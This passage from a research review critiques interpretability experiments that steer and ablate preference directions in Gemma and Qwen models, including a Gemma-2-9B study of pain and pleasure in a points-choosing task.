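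The control, which removed a random direction, is harder to explain. It changed the choice on 4% to 25% of pairs, even though it took away only about 1.4% of each vector's length. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a random direction overlaps with some of the directions the model uses. But the preference direction should overlap with those at least as much, and steering along a random direction had no effect on which task the model chose. Removal may have had more effect partly because it applies to every token, while steering applies only to the task tokens. Until someone explains this control, the removal experiment is weaker evidence for redundancy than it seems.

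### Why did steering fail on Qwen?

Steering hardly changed Qwen-3.5-122B's choices in the ten-pair pilot described earlier. The probability of picking the boosted task changed by −0.05 to +0.06 at the six layers tested. Stronger steering didn't help. Even with an added vector twice as long as the activations, the change stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 and showed no trend.

Gilg and colleagues point to Qwen's mixture-of-experts architecture, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. They cite earlier work in which steering along a single direction was less effective in such models, and methods that took account of the router worked better.

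Another possible explanation is the choice of layers. On Gemma, steering works best between layers 17 and 26 of 62, which is 27% to 42% of the way through the network. The pilot on Qwen tested layers at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%, none of them in the range where steering works best on Gemma. It applied all the stronger pushes at the 79% layer, well past the depth where steering collapses on Gemma. Qwen may process its choices at different depths, but the pilot doesn't rule out that steering would work at 35%.

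A push of 200% barely affects Qwen's choices, which is also suspicious, because a push of only 10% makes about one in ten of Gemma's replies incoherent. The late layers may no longer matter for Qwen's choices, or something may have gone wrong with the intervention. A control used in a smaller study of pain and pleasure could show which explanation is right.

### Pain and pleasure in a smaller Gemma

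Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, asked Gemma-2-9B-it to pick 1, 2 or 3 and score that many points. In some prompts, picking 3 also brought a feeling of pain. In others, picking 2 brought pleasure. They subtracted the average activations for the pain prompts from the average for the pleasure prompts and used the result as a steering direction.

The probes separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly from the first layers on. This means little, because one kind contains the word "pain" and the other "pleasure", and because Bianco and Shiller tested the probes on the same prompts they had trained them on. Their baseline, which only counts words, scored 0.741 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and they acknowledge that regularities in the wording could explain the perfect separation. But a word count should also separate the prompts perfectly, so its lower score probably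 reflects a problem with the baseline.

Steering had a modest effect. Bianco and Shiller measured the difference between the model's scores for answering "2" and "3" before it converts them to probabilities. Without steering, the difference was 1.25, which gives "2" a probability of 78% if only these two answers are counted. At layer 15, the strongest steering towards pleasure raised this probability to 90%, and the strongest steering away from it lowered it to 42%, while weak steering had no effect. At layer 13, steering towards pleasure made "2" less likely instead. Removing the direction at layer 15 reduced the difference only from 1.25 to 1.125.

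This result resembles the one for Gemma-3-27B, where the direction is easy to read and removing it changes little, but steering is much weaker here. The task itself may explain this, because pain attached to 3 and pleasure attached to 2 both give the model a reason to pick 2. The direction from pain to pleasure doesn't match the difference between the two choices, so there is no strong reason to expect it to control the choice. The tests also cover only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, with few prompts and no measure of uncertainty.

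Their more useful control was to steer along the direction that the model's final step uses to favour "2" over "3", which must work if the intervention is set up correctly. At the same layer, the strongest steering along this direction moved the difference by 50 to 60, compared with about 1 to 1.5 for the direction from pain to pleasure. A similar control on Qwen would show whether the intervention affects the answer at all.

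In a preliminary check, Bianco and Shiller also found that the prompt's format affected how often the model gave up a point for pleasure. It did so in about 98% of replies when the prompt gave the pleasure as a number from 1 to 10, but in only one reply out of 400 when the prompt described it in words, from "extremely mild" to "exhilarating". The model nearly always avoided pain in both formats.

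The paper suggests, as future work, training a direction on the numerical prompts and testing it on the verbal ones. Because the model's choices differ so much between the two formats, this would be an unusually clear test of what the direction represents. If it represents how pleasant the described experience is, "exhilarating" pleasure should score about as high as pleasure rated 10. If it represents how strongly the pleasure attracts the model, the verbal descriptions should score far lower.
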